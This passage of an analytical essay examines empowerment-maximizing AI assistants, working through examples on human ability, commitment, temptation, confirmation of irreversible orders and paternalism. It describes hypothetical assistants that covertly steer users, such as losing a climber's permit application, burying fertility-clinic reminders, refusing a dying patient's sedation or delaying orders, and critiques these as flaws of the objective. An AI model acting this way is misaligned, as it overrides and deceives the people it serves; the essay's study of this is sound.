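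Making each choice easier may not relieve choice overload, judging by the title of a 2026 study, *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*. It may still sometimes be a good alternative to cutting the menu.

### A stranger's PIN and other impossible choices

A wrong model of human ability can also lead an assistant to misjudge which actions are possible. For example, channel capacity counts a stranger's cryptocurrency as within your reach because you could type the password. Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* traces this mistake to treating a person as a black box outside the world that can output any sequence. A brain has to work out what to type, and no feasible amount of thinking will produce a stranger's password. Cannell suggests counting only the actions a person could realistically come up with.

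A Boltzmann model doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose someone chooses the wrong item from a six-item menu only once in 1,000 tries, which corresponds to a β of about 8.5. The same person is now at a cash machine with a stranger's bank card and wants the money. There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, and only the right one has a value of 1 to them. The formula gives them a probability of e^8.5 / (e^8.5 + 9,999), or about one in three, of entering it. Their real chance is one in 10,000. The model assumes that people tend to choose better options, but it doesn't account for whether they know which options are better. Heitzig and Potham allow for more detailed human models that include what a person knows, but the simple model in their menu calculation leaves this out.

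Cannell argues that these problems matter little for AI safety, because any powerful AI will have to understand the limits of its own actions to be effective. But an AI that overestimates itself fails at its own tasks, which gives it a reason to correct the error. If it overestimates a user, the user fails instead, and the AI may not notice if it doesn't know the user's goal. Cannell also proposes that an AI will at first use its model of itself as a template for modelling others. If so, an AI that is better than people at remembering, reading or planning would start by overestimating them.

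### Disability, skill and practice

Suppose a building has eight rooms on each of two floors, and the lift is broken. Someone who can climb stairs can reach 16 rooms, which gives them 4 bits of empowerment, while a wheelchair user can reach 8 and has 3 bits. Repairing the lift would give the wheelchair user 1 more bit. An assistant that models the user as able to climb stairs will calculate no gain from the repair and leave the lift broken.

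Suppose the assistant wrongly models the wheelchair user as unable to open doors. It will overestimate the benefit of following them around and opening every door, when they would rather it fixed the lift. Capacity and goal-attainment power both lead to these mistakes, because both start from a list of what the person can do.

A single β also lumps together difficulties that need different kinds of help. Someone with a tremor might press the right button on a six-button screen 60% of the time and hit a neighbouring one otherwise. Someone who can't read the labels might have the same success rate. An assistant given only β could do little for either person except change the number of buttons. If larger buttons raised the first person's success rate to 90%, their power would rise from 1.1 bits to 2.3 without removing any options. The second person needs pictures or a spoken menu.

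Whether capacity reflects the tremor depends on what the designer counts as an action. If an action is a button press, the person can reach all six results and has the full 2.58 bits, so larger buttons don't raise the score. If an action is an attempt to press a particular button, the tremor is noise in the channel, and larger buttons do raise the score.

Goal-attainment power carries the opposite risk for people who make many mistakes. With ζ = 2, offering a second option raises the score only if the person picks the right one more than 71% of the time. Someone who picks correctly 70% of the time would get only one option, even though they usually know what they want and can say so. An AI that underestimates someone who chooses perfectly well could also offer them only one option, and they would then have no opportunity to show their ability.

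Ability also changes with practice. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach people useful skills, but describe this as an intuition rather than a result. Whether it does so depends on its model of the human. Suppose a lesson takes a day, during which the person's power is zero, and raises their β from 2 to 3. From the next day on, their power is 2.4 bits a day instead of 1.1. If the assistant's model includes this improvement and the assistant adds up the daily scores, the lesson is worthwhile with any daily discount factor above about 0.46. If the model treats β as fixed, it predicts a loss of 1.1 bits and no later gain, so the assistant will keep shortening the menu instead.

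### Can an assistant learn ability without learning goals?

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant might estimate β from observations, but a person's choices depend on both their ability and their goals. Suppose someone presses a button to order tea or coffee, and orders tea 80% of the time. They may always want tea and press the wrong button one time in five, which would give them a goal-attainment power of 0.36 bits. Or they may want coffee one time in five and never make a mistake, which would give them 1 bit. Many combinations in between would produce the same orders, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't help the assistant tell them apart.

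Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring goals partly because behaviour doesn't uniquely identify a person's goals. But for the same reason, behaviour alone doesn't identify the person's β, which a goal-agnostic assistant needs to calculate goal-attainment power.

One way around this is to give people a goal instead of guessing theirs. The assistant could ask someone to press a named button and count the errors. If they succeed 60% of the time with six buttons, then e^β = 5 × 0.6/0.4 = 7.5, so β is about 2. The assistant can also observe some physical limits, such as how far a person can reach, without knowing what they want. For estimating β, Heitzig and Potham cite a study that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. Such recordings might show that someone is struggling without showing what they are trying to do.

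Such measurements may not carry over to everyday choices. A person can be quick at pressing named buttons and still be unsure which pension to choose, and their β may drop when they are tired. Everyday mistakes would be more informative, but an assistant can recognize them only if it learns something about what the person meant to do. Someone who presses "undo" after ordering coffee, for example, probably made a mistake and probably didn't want coffee. An assistant could use the likely mistake to update β and discard the evidence that the person didn't want coffee, but that evidence is the most useful thing it learned about the order.

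## People who want fewer options: savings locks, treatment directives and having a child

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family then has far fewer places to choose from for a holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason.

Suppose a couple can travel to any of 64 places, which gives them 6 bits of empowerment. With a baby they can manage only 8 places, or 3 bits. An assistant that maximized this score could keep them from having a child without forbidding it, by filling their calendar with trips or putting the fertility clinic at the bottom of a long list of reminders. Goal-attainment power has the same problem. If having a child is added to the list of goals, the couple can reach 65 goals while they wait, which raises their score slightly, from 6 to 6.02 bits.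 Once the baby arrives, they can reach only 9 goals, and the score falls to 3.17 bits.

The example leaves out everything that only parents can do, so having the baby might score higher in a more detailed model. But the couple's decision shouldn't depend on that score.

### Why people give up options

Parents give up holidays because they want a child more. Other people give up options to protect themselves from their own later choices, like a gambler who asks a casino to refuse them entry. The economist Thomas Schelling described a third reason in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*: someone who can't back down may win more concessions from other people.

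In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can get $16,000 from him or at most $15,000 from somebody else.

If an assistant counts only the prices the buyer can afford, the bet lowers his score. But if it counts the goals he can reach, including owning the house for $16,000, the bet can raise his score, provided the assistant's model predicts that the seller will accept that price. An empowerment measure can accommodate this kind of commitment more easily than one meant to resist temptation, because the buyer gains something he couldn't reach before.

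### A burger on the menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. They consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it. For example, a diner books a restaurant in the morning and is equally likely to want fish or pasta that evening. The dish they want will be worth 10 and the other dish 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the two is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. More dishes can't make the diner worse off, because the diner can ignore unwanted ones. Channel capacity rises even if the diner would never order the added dishes.

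Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop the assumption that people can ignore an option at no cost. Someone prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger at lunchtime, so they may choose a vegetarian restaurant to keep hamburgers out of reach. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the items on the menu. Here u is how good an item is when the person has no alternative, and v is how tempting it is. The person picks the item with the highest u + v. The formula then subtracts the temptation of the most tempting item on the menu, whether or not they eat it.

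Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 6 and v = 5. The salad-only menu is worth 10. With both on the menu, the person chooses the burger because its u + v is 11 and the salad's is 10, and the menu is worth 11 − 5 = 6. The last column of the table gives the results for a less tempting burger.

| Menu | Burger with v = 5 | Burger with v = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Eats salad, worth 10 | Eats salad, worth 10 |
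| Burger only | Eats burger, worth 6 | Eats burger, worth 6 |
| Both | Eats burger, worth 6 | Eats salad, worth 7 |

When v is 3, the person eats the salad whether or not a burger is on the menu, but resisting the burger lowers their utility by 3, so they would still prefer a menu without it.

An older approach, which began with the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, assumes that a person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that removing the burger is then never a clear improvement, because it makes the lunchtime self worse off. In their own model the preferences stay the same, so the person is better off without the burger. The two models predict the same behaviour for someone who always gives in, so an assistant that only watches what people do can't tell whether removing the burger would help the person or just favour the morning self over the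 lunchtime self.

People can also want flexibility about some things and commitment about others. A diner, for example, may want a choice of main courses but no dessert trolley. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to allow for both.

Measures of empowerment account only for the wish for flexibility. Channel capacity is 0 bits for the salad-only menu and 1 bit for the menu with both salad and a burger. Modeling temptation accurately doesn't change this result much. Suppose a diner who sets out to eat salad gives in and eats the burger half the time, while a diner who sets out to eat the burger always succeeds. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's measure of goal-attainment power is log₂(0.5² + 1²), or 0.32 bits, with both items on the menu and 0 bits with salad alone. If the diner always gives in, both menus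 score 0. Removing the burger never raises the score, because the measure counts eating it as a goal like any other.

### Bank clients who locked up their savings

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would choose such a restriction for their own money. They worked with a small rural bank in the Philippines, which offered some of its clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or amount the client had chosen, except in cases such as a medical emergency. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted. Most of them also paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock.

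The trial compared 842 clients assigned to the offer with 469 who were not contacted. After 12 months, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the first group than in the second, or roughly 81% of what clients had held at the start. This average includes people who declined the account. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Half of the new accounts held nothing beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

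A third group received a visit that encouraged them to save in their existing accounts. The average gain from the locked account over encouragement alone was not statistically significant. Because a few large savers can distort an average, Ashraf and colleagues also counted how many people had increased their savings at all. That share was 5.6 percentage points higher with the offer than with encouragement, a statistically significant difference. The people who used the lock seem to have been content with it, since clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year.

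In an earlier survey, some women had preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one in a month, but were willing to wait the extra month when both payments were moved half a year later. They were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, as one would expect if they knew they were prone to temptation. Some clients may instead have wanted to keep money away from relatives. For them, the lock would be closer to Schelling's bet, because its purpose would be to change what other people can ask for.

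An ordinary account lets a client do everything a locked one allows, and also withdraw early. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would therefore have no reason to mention the lock. But an assistant that locked everyone's savings would have overridden the wishes of the 72% who declined. To know whom to offer the lock to, the assistant has to ask or otherwise learn something about what each person wants.

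### Patients who planned for a crisis

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which people with a mental illness state, while they are well, how they want to be treated in a crisis. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of these documents in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had been hospitalized against their will in the past year. Half received a form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. The rest received usual care and could write a directive on their own.

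| Result over 12 months | Form and peer worker (196 people) | Usual care (198 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Had at least one compulsory admission | 27.0% | 39.9% |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 35.7% | 39.9% |

The fall in compulsory admissions was statistically significant, but the small difference in total admissions was not. Everyone admitted to hospital under usual care had at least one compulsory admission. In the other group, 17 of the 70 people admitted had only voluntary admissions.

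Participants who had received the form also scored higher on a questionnaire called the Empowerment Scale (16.8 against 10.2 out of 100), which is unrelated to channel capacity. About a third of participants missed the final interview, and everyone knew which group they were in, so the questionnaire results are less reliable than the hospital records.

Only 29 people in the first group used their directive during a crisis, so the conversations with peer workers may explain part of the benefit. French directives had no formal legal framework, so patients were stating their wishes rather than binding themselves. The trial is good evidence that planning ahead can spare people coercion, but it didn't test whether they would benefit from a directive they couldn't revoke.

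### Looking further ahead

Defenders of empowerment can answer the problem of temptation by arguing that addiction destroys many more options than a lock does, so an assistant that plans far enough ahead should help people lock away an addictive drug.

Suppose someone has eight ways to spend each day, and a cabinet of addictive pills adds a ninth. Taking the pills leaves them only two ways to spend every later day. The assistant adds up their daily capacity and can lock the cabinet. With the lock, they have 3 bits a day. Without it, they have 3.17 bits a day until they take the pills and 1 bit a day afterward. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the lock gives the higher total if their chance of taking the pills is above about 0.9% a day. With a factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.09% a day.

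A longer horizon therefore helps only if the assistant expects the person to take the pills at some point. If its human model assumes that people avoid mistakes like this, it puts the chance at zero and leaves the cabinet open however far ahead it looks. Critics object that the assistant therefore needs a model of human irrationality, and that building one is a large part of the difficulty a goal-agnostic assistant was supposed to avoid.

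The defenders reply that the assistant can rely on its own knowledge of the world. A toddler doesn't understand what a stair gate is for, but the assistant can foresee the fall. This reply is reasonable where good statistics exist. The assistant could, for example, estimate the missing probability from relapse rates without any theory of why people relapse.

But an assistant can't tell whether a choice is a mistake just by predicting it. It might predict with some confidence that a couple who are trying for a baby will have one and then have fewer options for many years, but nothing in its calculation distinguishes the baby from the pills.

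A longer planning horizon makes the problem worse for commitments that never lead to enough new options to replace the ones they remove. Suppose a religious vow reduces someone's empowerment by 1 bit a year for the rest of a very long life. The total discounted loss is 10 bits with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and 100 bits with a factor of 0.99, so an assistant that gives more weight to the future has a stronger incentive to talk them out of the vow.

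An assistant that maximizes empowerment could help people save and then interfere with how they spend the money. About 20% of the clients who opened a locked savings account were saving for education, and 47% for celebrations such as Christmas, birthdays and local fiestas. A far-sighted assistant might approve of the lock in both cases, because the clients end up with more money to spend. It would then have a reason to discourage them from spending it on a celebration, because they would have less left for other things.

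### Promises made by the assistant

An assistant can also bind itself, without removing any of the person's own options. Suppose someone can reach a clinic in two steps through a gate that the assistant controls, or in five steps by another road. If they try the gate and find it shut, the whole journey takes seven steps. The assistant intends to open the gate, but the person thinks there is a one in five chance that it will. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, they value trying the gate at 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.54, and the other road at 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so they take the other road. If the assistant promises to open the gate and they believe it, they take the short route, which is worth 0.81.

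Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this for an assistant that always picks the top-scoring action and a single person who plans perfectly. Committing to what it would have done anyway scores at least as high as anything else the assistant can do. The person can then reach their goals at least as well as before, and usually better, because they no longer have to guard against things the assistant won't do. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity has no such reason to commit, because its score doesn't depend on what the person believes.

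A complete plan is usually too complicated to explain, so Heitzig and Potham also suggest giving the person a few buttons. Each would commit the assistant to one way of behaving, and the assistant would choose the set of buttons that best covers the person's possible goals. The proof assumes that the assistant's plan already deals correctly with everything that might happen. A real assistant may have the wrong model of the world, and a binding promise would then prevent it from correcting its mistake.

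### Asking before doing something irreversible

Some orders are mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a user who wants the assistant to do either A or B, neither of which it can undo. The user says the wrong thing with probability ε each time. Before the user speaks, the assistant commits to a number k, the number of times in a row that it must hear the same answer, including the original order. If the answers differ, they start again. The chance of getting the right result, discounted for delay, is

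C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq)

where γ is the user's discount factor per step, p = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the chance that all k answers are right, and q = 1 − p − εᵏ is the chance that they differ. The table uses γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%.

| Times the assistant asks back | It does what the user wants | Average number of steps | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
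| 6 | Over 99.9% | 14.6 | 0.868 |

The best value is k = 2, meaning the order and one confirmation. Asking six times almost eliminates mistakes but takes so long that the user would be better off with an assistant that obeyed immediately. With an error rate of 10%, immediate obedience is best if delay matters enough to the user that γ is below about 0.94. Asking more often also stops helping people who make very many mistakes, because they often fail to confirm a correct order. At γ = 0.99, the best number of confirmations is two for an error rate of 30%, but one for an error rate of 48%. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity wouldn't ask at all, because capacity doesn't account for mistakes.

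The formula assumes that each answer has an independent chance of being a mistake. That fits someone who presses the wrong button, but not someone with a craving, who would confirm the order for a burger every time. For them, asking for confirmation only adds delay, and C falls from 0.891 to 0.882. A restriction they chose in the morning would work better.

Heitzig and Potham assume that the assistant weighs only the user's present power when it picks k. An assistant that also weighs the user's future power has another reason to wait, because carrying out an irreversible order ends the user's choice between A and B. Suppose the user makes no mistakes and can switch between the two until the assistant acts. With ζ = 2, the user has 1 − 0.029n bits of power when n steps remain before the assistant acts, and 0 bits after it acts. If the assistant simply adds up these scores, acting after one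 step gives a total of 0.97 bits. The total rises with each further step of delay and peaks at 16.7 bits for a wait of 34 steps.

Heitzig and Potham combine power over time in a more complicated way, but they also note that delay leaves the user able to decide for longer. They expect the assistant to obey eventually, because the user could reach neither goal if it never carried out orders. In this example, the assistant takes 34 steps to obey a user who was right the first time, and the delay has the same cause as the lander copilot's hovering. Committing to ask once and then act would prevent the delay, but only if the assistant commits before it hears the order.

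## Patients and climbers: control and survival ranked above wellbeing

Parents and savers give up only some of their options, but some patients give up all of theirs for relief from pain, and some climbers risk all of theirs for an experience. Measures of empowerment have no term for relief or experience, so an assistant that maximizes such a measure counts only the options lost or put at risk.

### A patient who wants sedation

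Suppose a patient has two weeks to live and is in severe pain. Without painkillers, they can do only two different things in a day. A moderate dose lets them do eight, such as talking to a visitor or listening to music. Deep sedation ends the pain, but they will sleep until they die.

| Treatment | Pain (0 to 10) | Empowerment per day | Total over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 bit | 14 bits |
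| Moderate dose | 6 | 3 bits | 42 bits |
| Deep sedation | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximizes the total gives the moderate dose. Pain lowers the total only because it stops the patient from doing things. If the moderate dose weren't available, the assistant would leave the patient in pain rather than sedate them.

Adding freedom from pain to a list of goals barely helps. A patient on the moderate dose who could also have sedation on request can reach nine goals, so their goal-attainment power is 3.17 bits a day instead of 3. But the option raises the score only until the patient uses it. If they ask for sedation on the first day and the assistant agrees, their total is 3.17 bits, compared with 42 if it always refuses.

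Heitzig and Potham expect much the same when their assistant can give someone the means to harm themselves. The assistant weighs the power the person gains from having them against the power the person might later lose, so it provides the means only if it believes the person will most probably not come to harm. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham added that the assistant must also believe the person is sufficiently rational.

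### A climber and a 1% risk of death

A healthy climber with 40 years left to live wants to attempt a peak that kills 1 in 100 of the people who try it. The climber has 1,024 different ways to spend a year, or 10 bits. Being free to attempt the peak raises that to 1,152 ways this year, or 10.17 bits. If a bit-year is one bit of empowerment for one year, the sums are:

- **Empowerment at stake:** 10 bits × 40 years = 400 bit-years
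- **Cost of the risk:** 1% × 400 = 4 bit-years
- **Gain from the climb:** 0.17 bit-years

The assistant scores about 3.8 bit-years higher if it stops the climb, whether by persuading the climber or by losing the permit application. The calculation doesn't include what the climb means to the climber, so the result is the same for someone who has trained for this peak for 20 years and someone who agreed to it at a party.

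Death outweighs other harms because it ends all later empowerment. A bad knee injury might reduce the climber's empowerment by 1 bit a year, but death removes all 10. With these numbers, the assistant would allow the climb only if the risk of death were below about 1 in 2,400. It would also be stricter with the young, since the same 1% risk means an expected loss of 6 bit-years for someone with 60 years ahead of them and half a bit-year for someone with five.

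Discounting and a shorter planning horizon both reduce the cost of the risk, but it takes a lot of either to change the decision.

| How far the assistant looks | Empowerment at stake | Cost of a 1% risk | Does it stop the climb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years, no discounting | 400 bit-years | 4.00 | Yes |
| 40 years, yearly discount factor 0.9 | 98.5 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 40 years, yearly discount factor 0.5 | 20 | 0.20 | Yes |
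| One year | 10 | 0.10 | No |

The assistant lets the climber go only if the discount factor is about 0.4 or lower. At that level, next year counts for less than half as much as this year, and the assistant would give almost no weight to the worst effects of smoking, which come decades later.

The objective that Heitzig and Potham propose is stricter still, because it adds up a penalty for lack of power. For one person, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, the yearly penalty is 2^(−power), which is 1/1,024 at 10 bits and 1 at 0 bits. If a dead person counts as having 0 bits in every later year, a 1% risk of death raises the expected yearly penalty for a climber with 10 bits from about 0.001 to about 0.011. Even unlimited power after surviving would remove only the original 0.001, so under this objective no gain could justify a risk of death above 1 in 1,024.

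This result depends on how the designer models death. If the model stops when the person dies, the years after death carry no penalty. For the patient on the moderate dose, with 3 bits a day and a daily discount factor of 0.99, fourteen more days followed by death would add up to a penalty of about 2.5. Death today would carry a penalty of only 1, and so would get the better score. Continuing the model after the person dies prevents this, and a model that includes other people would have to continue anyway.

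### Paternalism without a view of the person's good

Paternalism means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. A father who hides his daughter's climbing boots has some idea of what is good for her, and she could argue that a long life without mountains would be a worse one. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has no such idea. It protects the climber's ability to do other things, whether or not she wants to do any of them.

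In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice isn't really voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows it even when the person knows the facts and has made up their mind. John Stuart Mill gave the standard example in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto a bridge certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn them, you may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous, you should warn them and let them decide, since only they can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

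The climber's peak is like the second kind of dangerous bridge. Correcting a climber who has misread the avalanche forecast would be soft paternalism, while stopping one who has understood it would be hard paternalism. Nothing in the sum distinguishes the two. This is an odd result for a goal-agnostic assistant, since part of its appeal was that it wouldn't impose anyone's idea of a good life.

### Fun, suffering and the wish to die

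Similar worries came up on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and rationality, in the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, split the essay's case into three claims: that advanced AIs will probably have a robust concept of empowerment, that a certain kind of training would make an AI maximize humanity's empowerment, and that this would be a good thing. He had doubts about all three. (On the first, he said he had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle.)

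He objected to the third claim, arguing that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. People and animals do things for fun long before they have any reason to think it will make them more powerful. An AI that maximized only empowerment would therefore pursue things for us that we don't want for ourselves.

Cannell replied that evolution produced fun and curiosity as approximations to empowerment. Even if that is true, a desire that evolved because it promoted empowerment isn't therefore a desire for empowerment. Pain presumably evolved because it makes animals protect their bodies, but a dying patient whose body can no longer be protected still wants the pain to stop.

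A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what such an AI would do if someone wanted to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell agreed that an AI devoted solely to that person's empowerment would never accept that choice. He thought an AI that empowered humanity as a whole might accept some suicides, because they would hardly lower humanity's total empowerment. That is a poor reason to allow a suicide, since the death of a person who wanted to live would hardly lower the total either.

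Stephen Zhao considered researching human empowerment but decided against it, partly because of this problem. His milder examples included tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. He thought suicide showed the conflict most clearly, because someone who wants to die and can't might feel worse and worse. He concluded that human empowerment is "not a safe target for optimization".

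In reply, Cannell conceded that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up future options for present pleasure, and an AI that maximized only empowerment would always oppose the purchase. He proposed that the AI learn people's short-term values more directly and use empowerment for the long term, which is why the title says "almost".

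This concession resolves the patient's case. With two weeks left, nearly everything the patient values is short-term, so the AI would act on the learned values. The climber's case is harder because the AI has to weigh a few weeks on a mountain against 40 years. It needs to know whether the climb is worth at least 3.8 bit-years to the climber, and it can't calculate that from empowerment.

It is also unclear where the short term should end. Zhao pointed out that too early a cutoff makes the AI short-sighted, while with too late a cutoff it never lets people spend their money. Cannell had argued that the lander copilot hovered only because the game was very short. A real pilot would have limited fuel and might live for years after landing, so a far-sighted copilot would land. That seems right for landers, but the climber's years ahead give a far-sighted AI a reason to oppose the climb.

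Cannell didn't change his position on suicide. He argued that any fully aligned AI would prevent it, so an empowerment maximizer that does the same is behaving as it should. He imagines a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray has caused a brain tumour. Before the tumour, the man would have wanted the AI to step in, and even afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell thinks most suicidal people would choose to end their suffering without dying if they could.

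Some evidence supports him. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm*, reviewed studies that followed people after hospital treatment for self-harm, and found that more than nine years later, around 7% had died by suicide. Most people survive such a crisis, which is a strong reason to protect someone in one. Feinberg's soft paternalism would usually allow this.

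But Cannell's argument assumes that the suffering can be ended some other way, which may not be true for the dying patient. Zhao answered that euthanasia is legal in several countries and that he considers it the moral choice in certain situations. In the Netherlands, for example, a doctor has to be satisfied that the request is voluntary and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, regardless of how many options the patient has left.

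### Being able to be well and being well

Sen's capability approach, which inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure, distinguishes what people are and do from what they are able to be and do. A fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat. Unlike a measure of nutrition alone, an empowerment score reflects this difference.

Sen also cared about how people's lives go, and he didn't think freedom always requires controlling things yourself. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he argues that a public policy that gets rid of malaria gives people more freedom to live as they would like, even though they don't control the policy. By the same reasoning, a nurse who keeps a patient asleep at the patient's request serves the patient's freedom, although the patient no longer controls anything.

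Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the approach, applies the distinction to health. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she argues that a government should make adults able to be healthy and then generally let them decide whether to live healthily. She allows exceptions, with a stronger case for protecting something against a person's own choices the more their other capabilities depend on it. Every other capability depends on staying alive, so this exception comes close to the assistant's reason for stopping the climb. But Nussbaum limits the exception by requiring respect for people's choices, and a sum of bit-years contains no such limit.

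### When control is good for people

In ordinary life, control and wellbeing often go together. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory in psychology treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, alongside competence and close relationships. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2018) combined studies from the United States and East Asia and found that people who reported more autonomy tended to report greater wellbeing in both places. This correlation doesn't show that autonomy causes wellbeing, because happier people may simply feel freer.

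Experiments give firmer evidence of a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Determination Theory-Informed Intervention Studies in the Health Domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2021) combined 73 studies of health programmes based on the theory. These programmes, which typically give people choices and explanations and avoid pressuring them, led on average to small improvements in physical and psychological health.

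Control can relieve pain. Many hospitals let patients recovering from surgery press a button for a dose of painkiller instead of waiting for a nurse. *Patient Controlled Opioid Analgesia Versus Non-Patient Controlled Opioid Analgesia for Postoperative Pain* (McNicol, Ferguson and Hudcova, 2015) combined 49 trials and found that patients with the button had somewhat less pain and were more satisfied, though they used more of the drug.

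An assistant that gives people more control will therefore often make them better off. But in self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly, in a way you endorse, regardless of how many options you have. A patient who asks for sedation and gets it has acted autonomously, but then has 0 bits of empowerment. If the assistant instead keeps a patient awake against their will, with eight things to do, that patient has 3 bits a day and very little autonomy. The research supports letting the patient decide more than it supports maximizing the patient's empowerment score.

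### Maximizing freedom or respecting it

An assistant that maximizes empowerment could still leave the decision to the climber if overruling them would lose more empowerment than it saved. Suppose the assistant's help is worth 1 bit a year to the climber, or 40 bit-years in all. If there is more than about a 10% chance that the climber would stop using the assistant after being overruled, the assistant preserves more empowerment by not interfering.

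This protects people only from interference they would notice. An assistant that quietly arranged the climber's holidays for the wrong season would lose no trust. The protection also fails when the danger is great enough. If the climb carries a 15% risk of death, stopping it saves about 60 bit-years, so the assistant would stop it even if the climber were certain to stop using it afterwards.

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who promotes freedom may restrict one person's freedom now to increase the total, while someone who honours freedom refuses to do that. An assistant that lets the climber go regardless of the total honours the climber's freedom and accepts a loss of 3.8 bit-years. It follows a rule of respect that maximizing empowerment doesn't provide.

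One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposed such a rule, under which an AI never acts on people without their permission. The AI would offer help like an old pop-up office assistant, asking "Would you like to try X which would help with that?" Sharma and colleagues take a related view, arguing that empowering people means treating values as something each person has to discover for themselves. Under their definition, an assistant that pressures the climber into acting against the climber's own values disempowers the climber, even if it adds decades to the climber's life.

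A rule of respect covers only the risks that people take with their own lives, not requests that endanger others. It also has to allow for people who are misinformed or in crisis. Here a goal-agnostic assistant can borrow from soft paternalism, because it can check some of what makes a choice voluntary without knowing the person's goal. It can ask whether the patient understands that they won't wake up. It can also ask the climber how dangerous they think the peak is, and correct them if they are wrong.

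## A user who asks for a dangerous capability

Some requests endanger other people rather than the user. Suppose a user has eight ways to spend the day, which gives them 3 bits of empowerment, and asks an assistant for the means to demolish any one of 56 buildings in their town. The user could then bring about 64 different results, which raises their empowerment to 6 bits. Channel capacity measures control over future states, whether the user demolishes a building or constructs one, so an assistant that maximizes it has a reason to agree.

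Goal-attainment power also rises to 6 bits if each demolition is a possible goal. Effective empowerment doesn't rise if the user never demolishes anything, but if they do, it is higher when their choice of building is harder to predict.

An assistant that serves only this user might still refuse for the user's own sake. It would protect the shop where the user buys food, because losing the shop would reduce what the user can do later. It would have no reason to protect a stranger's house, and helping to demolish one that limited what the user could do would serve its goal.

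### Counting the other 1,000 people

Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, the assistant tries in any one period to keep down the expected sum of everyone's penalties. Each person's penalty is 2^(−I), as in the climber's case, where I is that person's power in bits.

A hypothetical town has 1,001 people with 10 bits of empowerment each. One resident asks for a capability that would give them 3 more bits, but that they could also use to kill the other 1,000. The dead count as having 0 bits.

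- **Benefit:** the user's term falls from 1/1,024 to 1/8,192, which lowers the sum by about 0.00085.
- **Harm:** each death raises a term from 1/1,024 to 1, so 1,000 deaths raise the sum by about 999.

The two are equal when the chance of the killings is 0.00085/999, or roughly one in a million. The table compares this limit with the limits for two simpler objectives, assuming the deaths wouldn't affect the user's own options.

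| What the assistant counts | Benefit of agreeing | Harm if the user kills 1,000 people | Refusal scores better if the chance of this is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's bits | 3 bits | None | Never |
| Everyone's bits, added up | 3 bits | 10,000 bits | 1 in 3,333 |
| The sum of 2^(−I) | 0.00085 | 999 | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The last rule is so strict because, by its measure, a user with 10 bits has little left to gain. It is much less strict with someone who has little power. If the user had only 1 bit, like a prisoner who can do almost nothing, the same 3 extra bits would lower the sum by about 0.44, and the assistant would accept a risk of up to 1 in 2,300 that the user would kill 1,000 people.

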